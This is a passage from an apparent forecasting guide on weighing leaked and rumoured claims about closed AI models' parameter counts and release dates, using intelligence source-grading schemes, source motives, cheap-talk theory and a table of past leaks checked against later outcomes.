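The captains agreed much more about how to order the grades. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations of grades by each captain's probabilities, the average correlation across all pairs of captains was 0.89. Some of that agreement was to be expected, since hardly anyone would rank E5 above A1. Still, the grades seem decent for sorting reports but poor for telling another person how likely a report is to be true.

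One class of officers in the 1970s is weak evidence for exact numbers, but the US National Security Agency (NSA) had the same trouble with words. In a 2005 staff newsletter item, published in The Intercept's *Write Right* (2018), a reader asked whether "possible" and "probable" still stood for 20% and 80% confidence. The reply was that reporters should use terms they were comfortable with and could defend. Samet's captains put "probable" close to the NSA's old figure, but their average for "possibly true" was three times the old figure for "possible".

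Samet concluded that each report should instead carry one number, the probability that it is true, based on everything known, including the source's record. The Army would still keep that record for managing its sources and for cases where nothing else was known. Of the 37 captains, 21 favored a single scale, and only 8 wanted it to use only words. Samet expected "formidable problems" in getting people to give calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 70% of the reports they rate at 70% should prove true.

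More than four decades later, Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, reviewed methods of this kind and argued that they mask the grader's subjective judgment more than they guide it. They proposed replacing rigid, all-purpose scales with flexible guidelines suited to the context. For claims about closed models, the obvious way to do that is to ask a few questions about access, track record and detail instead of rating general reliability.

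### Could this person have seen the figure?

A source's letter grade reflects how often the source was right before, not whether they could know this particular fact. An engineer who runs a model for users has to know how much memory it fills, and so roughly how many total parameters it has, but may never learn how many tokens it was trained on. A chip supplier knows the size of an order. Someone in marketing may know only the launch date. A former employee's knowledge stops on their last day, and plans change after that.

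It's better to record a source's access separately, next to the letter grade, because people can work for the right company and still lack direct knowledge of what they claim. The CodeFusion researchers were at Microsoft but had no direct knowledge of GPT-3.5-turbo's size. A grader who looked only at their employer and publication record would have given them a B.

The NSA tried something similar with its own reports. The Intercept's *Pilot Effort Will Add ‘Intelligence Source Descriptors’ into NSA Reports* (2019) reproduces a 2006 announcement of four new fields for the agency's access to a communication, the identity of one or both parties, the source's reliability and any further comment. Readers could see how the agency got the information and how far it trusted the source.

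### Does the outlet say how its unnamed source knows?

Readers of a news story can't grade an unnamed source, but they can look at how the outlet describes it. "Two people who have seen the training plan" gives the number of sources and how they know. "A person with direct knowledge of the model" is less informative, because the knowledge might concern the model's launch and not its size. "People familiar with the matter" could describe almost anyone, including someone who heard the figure secondhand.

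Under the Associated Press's published rules, reporters may use material from an unnamed source only if it is information rather than opinion or speculation, they can't get it on the record, and the source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge. They normally need more than one such source, and they must explain why the source wanted anonymity. The New York Times requires at least one editor to know who the source is. These rules are a reason to give an unnamed source in such an outlet more credit than one on X, where no editor has asked how the person knows, although readers can't check whether a newsroom followed its rules in a particular case.

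US intelligence agencies have a sourcing standard, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206), whose current version dates from January 2015. The Federation of American Scientists also lists a December 2024 companion standard on citing public and commercially available information. A related directive on analytic standards, *ICD 203*, says analysts should identify the sources behind their judgments and use the source descriptors in ICD 206 to describe what affects each source's quality and credibility. Forecasters can do something similar by writing one sentence about the sourcing of every unverified figure in a spreadsheet. For example, "2.4T total, two employees via a newspaper, both saw the same document" is more useful six months later than "2.4T (reported)".

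### Has the source been right about this kind of claim?

Samet suggested that it might be worth rating a source's reliability separately for each kind of information it supplies. This is essential for AI leaks. Claims about launch dates are confirmed or refuted within weeks, so an account can build an impressive record on them, and its followers then tend to believe whatever it posts about architecture. But a leaker needs different contacts to learn about architecture than to learn launch dates. If none of an account's claims about model size have been confirmed or refuted, its grade for size is F, even if its record on dates is good.

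The grader should also measure a source's accuracy against all its predictions, including deleted ones. An account that posts ten launch dates and deletes the eight wrong ones looks perfect to a new follower, so the grader should use archived posts where they exist. Vague posts like "Something big is coming" shouldn't count as hits, because they are right nearly every week.

### Are there details that someone could check?

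Details count in a claim's favor only if they are hard to guess and somebody can test them. A source who says "2.37 trillion parameters" sounds better informed than one who says "about 2 trillion", but a liar can easily make up the extra digits. An unusual codename, the number of experts or an unannounced price is stronger evidence, because an error would soon be exposed. When a few such details prove right, other claims from the same document deserve more trust. Fortune's story on the Mythos drafts was strong because it gave names and quotations that Anthropic could have quickly denied.

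Missing details are also evidence about a source. Someone who has seen a model's specification would probably know whether a number referred to total or active parameters, even if they didn't mention it. If the person who posted the number can't say which it is when a follower asks, they probably got it from somebody else.

### Four sources on one model

This example grades claims about Heron, an invented model from an invented company, Alder. Suppose we estimate from Heron's price that it has between 1 and 4 trillion total parameters, and from its speed that it has between 60 and 120 billion active parameters. Four sources make claims about it. The anonymous account appears twice because it makes two claims.

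| Report | Access | Record on this kind of claim | Checkable detail | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder's technology chief, on a podcast: Heron is several times bigger than the last model | Direct | Three of four earlier technical remarks proved right | None, since Alder never published the last model's size | B2 |
| An established outlet, citing two employees who saw a design document: 2.4 trillion total parameters, 90 billion active | Direct, and the outlet says how | Two earlier reports on size, one right and one wrong | Two counts that outsiders can test against price and speed | C2 |
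| An analyst newsletter: about 3 trillion total parameters | Unclear, perhaps worked out from chip orders | Many estimates of size, none ever settled | One count, with no method | F3 |
| An anonymous account: 12 trillion parameters | Unknown | No claims about size ever settled | One count, total or active not stated | F4 |
| The same account: Heron launches in May | Unknown | Nine of eleven launch months right | A month, which will settle itself | B3 |

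The executive gets the best grade but supplies the least information. Suppose outsiders estimate that Alder's last model had between 0.3 and 1.5 trillion total parameters, and "several times" means three to six. Heron would then have between 0.9 and 9 trillion, a wider range than the one already estimated from its price. The remark is probably true, but it does little to narrow the forecast. The grade also doesn't account for what an executive gains when people believe a model is big.

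The outlet's report is the one to use. The outlet is a respected newspaper with an excellent record on boardroom news, but it gets a C here because it has published only two reports on model size, one right and one wrong. The claim gets a 2 because both counts fit evidence that didn't come from the employees. The two employees saw the same document, so they count as one source for its numbers.

The newsletter gets an F because nobody knows how often its analysts' estimates of size are right, though they may well be the most expert people in the table. Their figure is inside the expected range, but it gets only a 3 because the newsletter doesn't explain its method. If the analysts started from Heron's price, their figure was bound to fit that price.

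If a forecaster had given the anonymous account a single grade based on its launch dates, the 12 trillion figure would have received a B too. That figure is three times the top of the expected range if it means total parameters, and a hundred times the top if it means active ones. It gets a 4 rather than a 5 because the price could be a poor guide to size, so the figure is still possible. If the account is right about a May launch, its grade for launch dates will improve, but the 12 trillion figure will be just as doubtful as before.

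### Whether letter grades are too precise

Another careful person could grade this table differently, giving the outlet a B and the newsletter a C, and no measurement would settle who was right. A skeptic can fairly say that "C2" makes a hunch look like the result of a procedure. Irwin and Mandel make roughly the same complaint about the methods they reviewed. Using the averages from Samet's experiment as a conversion table could make this worse, because they record only what 37 captains believed about imaginary reports. Nobody checked how often real B2 reports were true, let alone B2 claims about language models.

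The objection is right about using the grades as measurements, but it is a weaker argument against using them to sort reports. When a forecaster has 30 rumors about a model and has to decide which five to look into, it doesn't matter much whether a report is a B2 or a C2, and Samet's captains agreed fairly well about which combinations of grades were better.

A probability of "65%" can be as much of a guess as a grade of "C2", but the forecaster can later compare it with what happened, which isn't possible with a label like "possibly true". The forecaster should therefore write a probability next to the grade, basing it on all the evidence rather than converting it from the grade.

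The written answers about access, record and detail matter more than either grade. If one person gives a report a B and another gives it a D, their notes will usually show that one of them knew about an earlier mistake by the source or had confused a launch date with a claim about size. They can then resolve the disagreement quickly, whereas without the notes they would probably just average the two grades to a C.

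## What a source gains from being believed

The grades for the four sources on Heron didn't account for their motives. Most people who know something about a closed model stand to gain or lose from what others believe about it. A forecaster therefore needs to work out whether each source would prefer the number to be too high or too low, and how much to correct for that.

### Who would like the number to be higher or lower

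Whether a source gains from a high or a low figure depends on what the figure measures as well as who the source is. A company leader raising money would like investors to think the next model is enormous and cheap to train.

| Source | Gains if people overestimate | Gains if people underestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Company leader raising money or recruiting | Size and ability of the next model | Costs and delays |
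| Employee with shares | The company's progress | Its problems |
| Rival | Size and running cost of the other company's model | How efficient that model is |
| Chip or server seller | Compute that future models will need | Savings from better methods |
| Short seller (an investor who profits when a share price falls) | Costs and delays | Ability and demand |
| Newsletter that sells access | How exclusive its information is | How uncertain its information is |
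| Account that lives on attention | Anything surprising | Whatever would make the news look ordinary |

These are guesses based on incentives, and nobody has measured how far off each group's figures are. People also have mixed motives. For example, an employee who owns shares may still leak bad news because of a quarrel with a manager.

Sellers sometimes repeat a customer's claim. In November 2025, Elon Musk told investors that Grok 5, the next major model from his company xAI, would have 6 trillion parameters. Michael Dell, whose company sells servers for AI data centers, then praised the "massive 6 trillion parameters" on X, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Reveals Grok 5 Coming in 2026*. Dell was thanking Musk for the news, so his post adds no evidence beyond Musk's statement.

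A newsletter's financial motive affects which stories it runs more than whether its figures are too high or too low. The Information's *Inside Musk's First Address to Cursor*, a subscriber exclusive, had "Grok Is Falling Behind" in its headline. A publisher earns more from a story like that than from a dull one. But it also loses subscribers if its exclusives keep turning out wrong, while an anonymous account whose followers pay nothing has much less to lose.

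### Why cheap talk still carries some information

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener can't check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modeled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who must act on what the sender says. They showed that cheap talk can carry information even when the sender would like the receiver to be somewhat wrong, but the information is coarse, and there is less of it the more the two parties' interests differ.

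Suppose a forecaster thinks that a model has between 0.1 and 10 trillion total parameters, with all sizes equally likely on a logarithmic scale. An executive knows the size and wants the forecaster to estimate 1.6 times the true figure. If the forecaster believed exact figures, the executive would report 1.6 times the true size. The forecaster would then start dividing by 1.6, the executive would inflate further, and soon the forecaster could learn nothing from exact figures.

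The forecaster can still believe two vaguer messages, "small" for 0.1 to 0.4 trillion parameters and "large" for 0.4 to 10 trillion. The forecaster guesses the middle of the stated range on a logarithmic scale, which is 0.2 trillion for "small" and 2 trillion for "large". An executive whose model has 0.2 trillion parameters would like the forecaster to guess 0.32 trillion. That is much closer to 0.2 than to 2, so the executive does best by truthfully saying "small". An executive whose model has exactly 0.4 trillion would like a guess of 0.63 trillion, which is a factor of 3.2 from either guess. The boundary falls at 0.4 trillion because the executive has no preference between the two messages there.

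The general result takes a little algebra. Rescale the forecaster's range to run from 0 to 1, and let b be the distance by which the executive wants the estimate to exceed the truth. At each boundary between two messages, the executive's preferred estimate must lie halfway between the two guesses, which makes every interval 4b wider than the one below it. N intervals fit into the range only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1

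so even two messages need b to be less than 1/4. In the example, a factor of 1.6 is a tenth of the hundredfold range on the logarithmic scale, so b = 0.1 and N can't exceed 2.

| Estimate the executive wants | Most messages that can carry meaning | What they stand for (trillion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| The true size | No limit | The exact size |
| 1.26 times the true size | 3 | 0.1–0.18, 0.18–0.86, 0.86–10 |
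| 1.6 times | 2 | 0.1–0.4, 0.4–10 |
| 3.2 times or more | 1 | 0.1–10, which the forecaster already knew |

A source who wants to seem big is more believable when claiming to be small, so claims of large size cover wider ranges. This also helps explain why the Alder executive can honestly say "several times bigger" and still give the forecaster little information.

The model assumes that the executive knows the truth, that the forecaster knows how much the executive would like to exaggerate, and that lying has no later consequences for the executive. Real executives also want to be believed next year, so their statements can be more informative than the table suggests. But many readers don't correct for exaggeration, which is one reason executives benefit from it.

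### Statements that cost the speaker something

A statement against the speaker's interest deserves more weight because the speaker would have little reason to make it if it were false. Elon Musk made one in court on April 30, 2026, while suing OpenAI. Semafor's *Elon Musk admits xAI distilled OpenAI models* (2026) reports that, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, he admitted that his company xAI had to some extent distilled OpenAI's models. TechRound, citing The New York Times, reports that his word was "partly".

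Suppose there was a 40% chance that Musk would admit xAI had distilled OpenAI's models if it had, and a 1% chance if it hadn't. The likelihood ratio is then 40, enough to take a forecaster from 20% to 91%. The admission was embarrassing and made under oath, where a lie is a crime. But it settles only whether xAI distilled the models at all, because "partly" could describe 1% of the training data or half of it. Musk also told the court that AI companies generally distill one another's models, which made xAI look better.

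People often follow a concession with a promise. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that on November 10, 2026, someone asked Musk whether Grok 4.8 could beat Claude Opus 5.5. Musk said that it couldn't, called Anthropic's model a masterpiece, and added that Grok 5 should surpass it, perhaps in two or three months. The concession is credible because Musk is unlikely to have invented it, but it doesn't support the prediction, which he had every reason to make.

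Legal liability works in a similar way. In the United States, investors can sue over a materially false statement in the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public, so lawyers go over the wording. SpaceX, which had acquired xAI in February 2026, filed one that spring. 凤凰网 reports that Musk said on April 8 that the Colossus II data center was training seven models, including one with 6 trillion parameters and one with 10 trillion. The summary in SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated June 1, describes the next models as "expected to scale toward multiple trillions of parameters". That would be true of a model with 2 trillion parameters or one with 10 trillion. SpaceX also disclaimed responsibility for information that others gave investors outside the prospectus.

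The two statements don't conflict, so the filing isn't evidence that Musk's figures were wrong. The company committed itself to much less where a false statement could lead to a lawsuit. A careful document is often reliable because it claims so little, so a forecaster shouldn't treat the filing as confirmation of the 6 or the 10.

Hard figures in a filing are more useful than the descriptions around them. SpaceX reported that its AI division lost about $2.5 billion from operations in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $818 million and capital spending of $7.7 billion. It put the combined computing power of Colossus and Colossus II at about 1.0 gigawatt, but also said it had been the first to build a "gigawatt-scale" training cluster. Colossus accounts for more than 300 megawatts, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026), which leaves roughly 700 for Colossus II.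 "Gigawatt-scale" is loose enough to include a 700-megawatt cluster, so a forecaster estimating compute should start from the megawatt figures.

Reports to regulators deserve extra weight if a false report carries a penalty. The forecaster still has to allow for a developer's motive to underreport compute when a rule applies only above a compute threshold. Regulators also keep many of these reports confidential, so outsiders may hear about them only secondhand.

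### Musk's figures for Claude

In April 2026 Musk posted on X about model sizes, and people read the posts as giving Claude Sonnet 1 trillion parameters, Claude Opus 5 trillion and Grok 0.5 trillion. The software company MindStudio quotes him as saying that Grok 4.2, the public model at the time, is "just 0.5t and is missing some important training data". The Claude figures are exactly two and ten times the Grok figure, so they are probably best read as a rough comparison between the companies' models rather than as two separate measurements.

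The claim "Opus is 5 trillion" is ambiguous. Anthropic has released several models called Opus, and they may differ in size. The figure more likely refers to total parameters than active ones, because processing each token with 5 trillion active parameters would take an extreme amount of compute.

Musk can find out Grok's size first-hand, but not Claude's. A rival could learn Claude's size from a shared supplier or from somebody it had hired from Anthropic, though neither is known to have happened here. Its engineers could also infer the size from Claude's price and speed, using what they know about the cost of running their own models. In that case, Musk's figure would be an informed inference, perhaps better than most outsiders could make.

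On May 6, about four weeks after the posts, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026) reproduces a post from that day in which Musk said he had spent a lot of time "last week" with senior members of Anthropic's team. Those meetings came too late to explain the April figures. Earlier talks about the deal might have revealed something, but a data center's owner mainly needs to know how many chips and how much power a tenant wants.

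The comparison made Grok look impressive for its size and gave Musk an excuse for its weaknesses, which were becoming hard to hide. Two weeks after the posts, Bloomberg's *Musk Makes $60 Billion Gamble After xAI Slips Behind in Coding* (2026) reported that some SpaceX engineers had been slow to adopt Grok because rival tools worked better, and that some xAI staff were using Claude. If Grok trailed only because it was small, the larger models in training would fix the problem. That explanation suited a company about to sell shares at a hoped-for valuation of $1.75 trillion. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) described the offering as depending more on expectations of future growth and investors' deference to Musk than on the existing business.

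All of these motives favor a high figure for Claude and a low one for Grok, so the forecaster should be most suspicious of the ratio between them. A small figure for Grok served Musk well here, so calling it "just 0.5t" was not a statement against interest, even though companies usually like to seem big.

A paper by Bojie Li of the startup Pine AI seemed to support the ratio. Li estimated model sizes from how many obscure facts the models knew, and got 5.3 trillion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.54 trillion for Grok 4.20, apparently the model that Musk called 4.2. But two researchers, Benjamin and Lawrence, reran Li's code and found that it scored small models too generously and that about a tenth of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems gave about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7, the next version, though they don't trust that figure as the true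 size either. So Li's results shouldn't make anyone much more confident in Musk's 5 trillion.

Motives can also change quickly. Once SpaceX was renting computing power to Anthropic, Musk had a new reason to speak well of Claude and its demand for compute. A forecaster should judge a source's interests as of the day of the statement.

### Musk's figures for Grok

Musk's record on Grok shows how well Musk's statements hold up when access isn't the problem.

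| Date | Musk's statement | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Grok 5 will have 6 trillion parameters and launch in early 2026 | Not released, size not officially published |
| April 2026 | Models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters are in training | Neither released as Grok 5 |
| Spring 2026 | Grok 4.5 will have 1.5 trillion parameters and launch in four to five weeks | Released July 8 |
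| November 2026 | Grok 5 should beat Claude Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months | Still open |

Musk clearly missed the first date for Grok 5. Grok 4.5 was probably late too, since his April roadmap implied a release by early June at the latest. Axios' *Scoop* gives the new model's prices but no parameter count. It also quotes Musk calling it "an Opus-class model". The phrase describes the model's ability, but a careless reader could combine it with the April posts and conclude that the model has 5 trillion parameters. Musk's roadmap had listed less than a third of that size.

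Late launches don't prove dishonesty. 凤凰网 reports that xAI's engineers spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models, which may have delayed the launch. Musk may have sincerely believed each date he gave. Either way, it makes sense for a forecaster to add several months to the next date.

The sizes are harder to judge. In November 2025 Musk told investors that Grok 5 would be twice the size of Grok 3 and Grok 4, which puts those at 3 trillion parameters each. By April the public model was Grok 4.2, at 0.5 trillion, a sixth of that. Both figures could be right if xAI had switched to a smaller model that was cheaper to run, or they could count different things. Each figure also suited the point Musk was making, since he gave the large one while describing an even larger successor and the small one while explaining what the current model lacked.

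None of this gives a factor by which to correct Musk's figures for Claude, because the settled claims are all about launch dates.

### Deliberate misdirection

A forecaster can usually guess which way exaggeration pushes a figure. Misdirection, an attempt to make people believe something false, can push it either way. An example is a fake training plan meant to get a rival's researchers to pursue the wrong approach. A company hunting for a leaker might also give different employees different false details and see which one appears online. Dividing a claimed figure by some factor doesn't correct for either tactic.

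There seem to be few documented cases of misdirection in the AI industry, and no well-established case of a developer planting a false parameter count. The nearest examples involve confusion about which model people were seeing. In spring 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o on a public comparison site under the name "im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot", which suggested a link to a much older model, and later confirmed what it was. In April 2025 Meta promoted the high ranking of a conversation-tuned version of Llama 4 that differed from the one it released. Meta had labeled that version experimental, but readers could easily assume the ranking applied to the released model. Successful misdirection might never be discovered, so the small number of known cases doesn't prove that it is rare. Still, careless sourcing is enough to explain a false figure like the 20 billion parameters reported in CodeFusion.

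A small chance of misdirection only slightly weakens ordinary evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks a leaked document giving a certain model size has a 50% chance of appearing if the size is right and a 5% chance if it is wrong, a ratio of 10. Suppose also that a company whose model is a different size has a 5% chance of planting a false document, and that one in ten such documents would give this figure. That adds about half a percentage point to the 5%, and the ratio falls to about 9. The possibility of misdirection matters more when a single leak would make a forecaster nearly certain.

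### How far to shift an estimate

Before comparing a source's number with other estimates, a forecaster can write down whether the source would prefer it to be too high or too low. The forecaster can then choose a factor to correct it by, based on the source's claims of the same kind that have already been settled. If there are none, reasonable starting points are 1.25 for a weak motive, 1.5 for an ordinary one and 2 or more for a strong one, though these are only judgments.

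The cheap-talk model suggests that a statement carries no information when the source wants the estimate to be off by a quarter or more of the forecaster's range on the logarithmic scale. A quarter of that range is a factor equal to the fourth root of the ratio between the highest and lowest plausible sizes. If the chosen factor is at least that large, the forecaster should ignore the figure and keep the prior. If it is smaller, the forecaster should divide the figure by the factor (or multiply, if the source wants the size to look small) and put a wide interval around the result.

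Suppose a forecaster thinks that Claude Opus has between 0.5 and 8 trillion total parameters. The top of that range is 16 times the bottom, and the fourth root of 16 is 2. If the forecaster treats Musk's motive as ordinary, they would divide his figure of 5 trillion by 1.5 to get about 3.3 trillion. Musk was probably passing on an estimate, so a 90% interval might run from a third of that to three times it, or about 1.1 to 10 trillion. A forecaster who started at 2 trillion should then move up somewhat, but not all the way to 3.3 trillion. If the forecaster treats the motive as strong, the divisor would be 2, which equals the fourth root, so they would ignore the figure. Either choice is defensible given how much Musk stood to gain.

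A statement against the source's own interest needs no correction for motive. A correction is also unnecessary when the source's low grade already reflects a habit of exaggerating, because it would count that habit twice.

It's easy to discount claims too heavily for motive, because everyone who speaks about closed models has one. A forecaster who is sure that Claude Opus is small could dismiss Musk's figure as a rival's excuse and a similar one from an Anthropic employee as boasting. A forecaster who is sure that it is large could dismiss anything Anthropic published, since the company has an interest in saying that its models need little compute. Each objection is reasonable, but someone who always finds one will never change their estimate. It helps to decide in advance what each source could say that would change the estimate, and to apply the same correction to figures that fit one's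 own view.

A source that gains from being believed has a motive to make a claim whether it is true or false. A leader whose company has trained an enormous model will want investors to know. If that leader would claim to have one 90% of the time when it is true and 45% of the time when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 2, and a forecaster who started at 25% should move to 40%.

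## How often past claims proved right

The likelihood ratio of 2 for the company leader came from two guesses. Forecasters seldom have anything better, but they can check the result against a base rate. To get a base rate for claims about AI models, a forecaster has to collect old claims and count how many proved right. Deciding which claims to include and what counts as right takes much more thought than the arithmetic.

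### Rules to fix before counting

A person who already knows how each story ended can reach almost any hit rate by bending the rules along the way, so it's better to write them down first. These four are enough for a small table:

1. A claim counts if a leaked document or somebody who professed to know made it public before the truth came out, and if it was specific enough to be wrong. It counts once, however many sites copied it. A report can make up to three claims: that a model exists or is coming, that it will launch by some date, and that it has a certain size. If the developer has already acknowledged the model, its existence is no longer a claim.

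2. Only the developer's own statement or published weights can settle a claim.

3. An existence claim is right if the model comes out within a year. A date is right if the model comes out in the stated period. A size is right if the total parameter count is within 20% of the true figure.

4. Claims that nobody has settled stay in the table, marked as open.

Counting only specific statements from people who said they knew excludes a lot of chatter. In January 2025, rumors spread that OpenAI was on the brink of superintelligence, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told fans to lower their expectations (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*). That rumor is excluded because no launch or published figure could have settled it.

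The same rule excludes two wrong guesses about the Chinese company DeepSeek. In March 2026 a free model called Hunter Alpha appeared on the platform OpenRouter without a developer's name. The Express Tribune's *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) carried a Reuters story about speculation that it was DeepSeek's next model, V4. It could take in a million tokens at once, as people expected of V4, but it was Xiaomi's, according to The Standard's *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4*. Gizmochina (2025) made the other guess, announcing that DeepSeek's R2 would launch that August based on a hint from DeepSeek's own chatbot, though a chatbot doesn't normally know its developer's launch schedule. Leaving out these two misses makes the record look slightly better.

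Press reports can't settle a claim because they are usually its source. The Memo's *PaLM 2 release* (2023), a newsletter issue about a Google model, gives the model's size as 340 billion parameters, "confirmed by CNBC". But CNBC's report was itself the claim, and Google hadn't published a figure.

The tolerance for claims about model size has to allow for rounding, because developers round too. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 116.8 billion parameters, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so a 1% tolerance would count the "120b" in its name as an error.

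An existence claim without a deadline can hardly ever be wrong, because the model might still appear. In May 2023 The Information, citing one person with knowledge of the plan, reported that OpenAI was preparing an open-source model. Cointelegraph's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI is releasing an open-source AI model* (2023) notes that the report gave no date. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. A forecaster who expected an open model within months would have waited more than two years, so the claim counts as wrong.

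Claims that remain unsettled are easy to forget. News organizations are inconsistent at best about following up the rumors they carry, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. One unsettled claim came from Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, who said that DeepSeek had as many as 50,000 high-end Nvidia chips that the US had banned for export to China. He has produced no evidence for this, according to StratNews Global. Anyone who counts only settled claims would miss this one and would not learn how often rivals' claims stay unsettled.

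### Thirteen reports from 2021 to 2026

| Report | Kind of source | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2021: GPT-4 will have about 100 trillion parameters | Head of a chip company | OpenAI's chief executive denied it | Size wrong |
| Mar 2023: GPT-4 has 1 trillion parameters | News site, eight unnamed people | Nothing from OpenAI | Size open |
| Mar 2023: OpenAI is training GPT-5 | Open letter | OpenAI's chief executive denied it | Existence wrong |
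| May 2023: PaLM 2 has 340 billion parameters | Broadcaster | Google said only that it was smaller than PaLM | Size open |
| May 2023: OpenAI is preparing an open-source model | News site, one unnamed person | Released August 2025 | Existence wrong |
| Jul 2023: GPT-4 is a mixture of experts with about 1.8 trillion parameters | Analyst newsletter | Nothing from OpenAI | Size open |
| Nov 2023: OpenAI has a new reasoning method, Q* | News agency, unnamed people | Reasoning model o1 released September 2024 | Existence right |
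| Oct 2024: OpenAI will launch Orion by December | News site, unnamed people | Released as GPT-4.5 in February 2025 | Existence right, date wrong |
| Feb 2025: DeepSeek will launch R2 by early May | News agency, three unnamed people | No R2 within a year | Existence wrong, date wrong |
| Apr 2025: R2 has 1.2 trillion parameters | Anonymous online post | No R2, and V4 has 1.6 trillion | Size wrong |
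| Jul 2025: OpenAI's open model could launch the next week | News site, unnamed people | Released August 5 | Date wrong |
| Aug 2025: OpenAI's open model has 120 billion parameters and 128 experts | Leaked configuration file | Published weights match | Size right |
| Apr 2026: DeepSeek V4 will launch in late April with about 1 trillion parameters | Press, unnamed people | Released April 24 with 1.6 trillion | Existence right, date right, size wrong |

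The claim that GPT-4 would have 100 trillion parameters came from Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, who told Wired that he based it on talking to OpenAI. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4*, by the blogger who first spread the claim, reports that the blogger's 2021 article reached 100,000 views and that OpenAI's Sam Altman denied the figure soon afterward. But charts comparing GPT-3 with a gigantic GPT-4 went viral only after ChatGPT launched more than a year later, when two of them got about 5 million views. Altman then called the claim "complete bullshit" in an interview, according to Futurism. OpenAI never published GPT-4's true size, so judging the claim false depends on Altman's denial. Still, even the 17 trillion that outsiders estimated from OpenAI's loss chart was only about a sixth of Feldman's figure.

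An early version of an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI research alleged that OpenAI was already training GPT-5. That claim also fails, because Altman denied it: "We are not and we won't be for some time", according to BigDATAwire (2023).

Denials are weaker evidence than published weights. In October 2024, The Verge reported that OpenAI planned to launch a model called Orion by December, and OpenAI CEO Sam Altman dismissed the story as fake news. The following February, he confirmed that Orion was the internal name for GPT-4.5. The report was right about the model but wrong about the date, so a forecaster who took the dismissal as a denial of both would have been misled about the model.

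Of the claims marked right, the one about Q* is the least certain. Reuters reported in November 2023 that some OpenAI staff saw a method called Q* as a possible breakthrough, and Altman later referred to an "unfortunate leak" without describing what had leaked. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project had become known as Strawberry, and in September OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers. o1 fits the reports, but most of the connection between it and the codenames was made by the press rather than OpenAI.

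The three unresolved claims all concern the size of models that stayed closed. Computing's *Google's new AI training data fivefold larger than predecessors* repeats CNBC's figures for PaLM 2, which were 340 billion parameters and 3.6 trillion tokens, compared with 540 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens for the original PaLM. Google has confirmed that PaLM 2 is smaller than PaLM, which is consistent with 340 billion parameters but equally consistent with 100 billion or 500 billion.

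Two reports of GPT-4's parameter count conflict. Semafor reported 1 trillion, citing eight people familiar with the inside story, according to a footnote in Thompson (2023), which itself lists 1.76 trillion. SemiAnalysis gave about 1.8 trillion, with two of the model's 16 experts processing each token, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). In a March 2024 keynote, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, referred to a "GPT-MoE" with 1.8 trillion parameters, and Windows Report's *The 1.8T (trillion) parameters GPT-MoE might be GPT-4* (2024) suggests that he may have accidentally revealed GPT-4's size. Nvidia supplies OpenAI's chips and may well have known the figure, but it could also have taken it from the widely known rumor. Under the 20% rule, at least one of the reports of 1 trillion and 1.8 trillion must be wrong, but outsiders can't say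 for certain which.

Some wrong dates were probably accurate reports of a plan that later changed, so even a leaker with perfect access to the schedule would get some dates wrong. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's open language model is imminent* carries the July 2025 story that OpenAI's open model would debut "as soon as next week". Days later, Altman said the company had indeed planned to launch it the next week but was delaying it for more safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra that year to add safety testing.

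### Why models with open weights are the best test

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can count the parameters instead of relying on a denial or a hint. Open weights settled three of the four settled claims about size in the table. The fourth is the claim of 100 trillion parameters, which Altman denied.

The gpt-oss leak proved very accurate. Shortly before the release, developers found copies of the model files under accounts that included OpenAI team members. TAO Daily's *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent* describes a configuration file for a model with about 120 billion parameters and 128 experts, four of which process each token. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) gives the same expert counts and 117 billion parameters. It also includes a demonstration in which the model searches the web for leaks about itself and finds the correct details,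 including its 36 layers.

The R2 rumor looked just as detailed. It began in April 2025 with an anonymous Chinese post, whose author's username the forum user brucethemoose translated as "Veteran Crypto Investor Watching from Afar". According to the post, R2 had 1.2 trillion total parameters and 78 billion active ones, the chips ran at 82% utilization, and each token cost 97.3% less than with GPT-4 Turbo. NDTV, citing the South China Morning Post, repeated the 97.3% figure but compared R2 with GPT-4o instead. By August, Gizmochina was attributing the 1.2 trillion figure to "sources familiar with its development".

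DeepSeek never released an R2. In February 2025, Reuters cited three people familiar with the company as saying that DeepSeek was hurrying to launch one, and two of them said the launch was originally planned for early May, according to Dawn's *DeepSeek rushes to launch new AI model as China goes all in* (2025). Anonymous sources later blamed technical problems with training on Huawei's chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). DeepSeek's first major release after R1 was V4, according to Quartz's *DeepSeek is back with a new open-source AI model* (2026). The developer's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), lists 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters for V4-Pro, the larger version. Even if V4 is R2 under another name, the post's total was 25% too low and its active count 59% too high.

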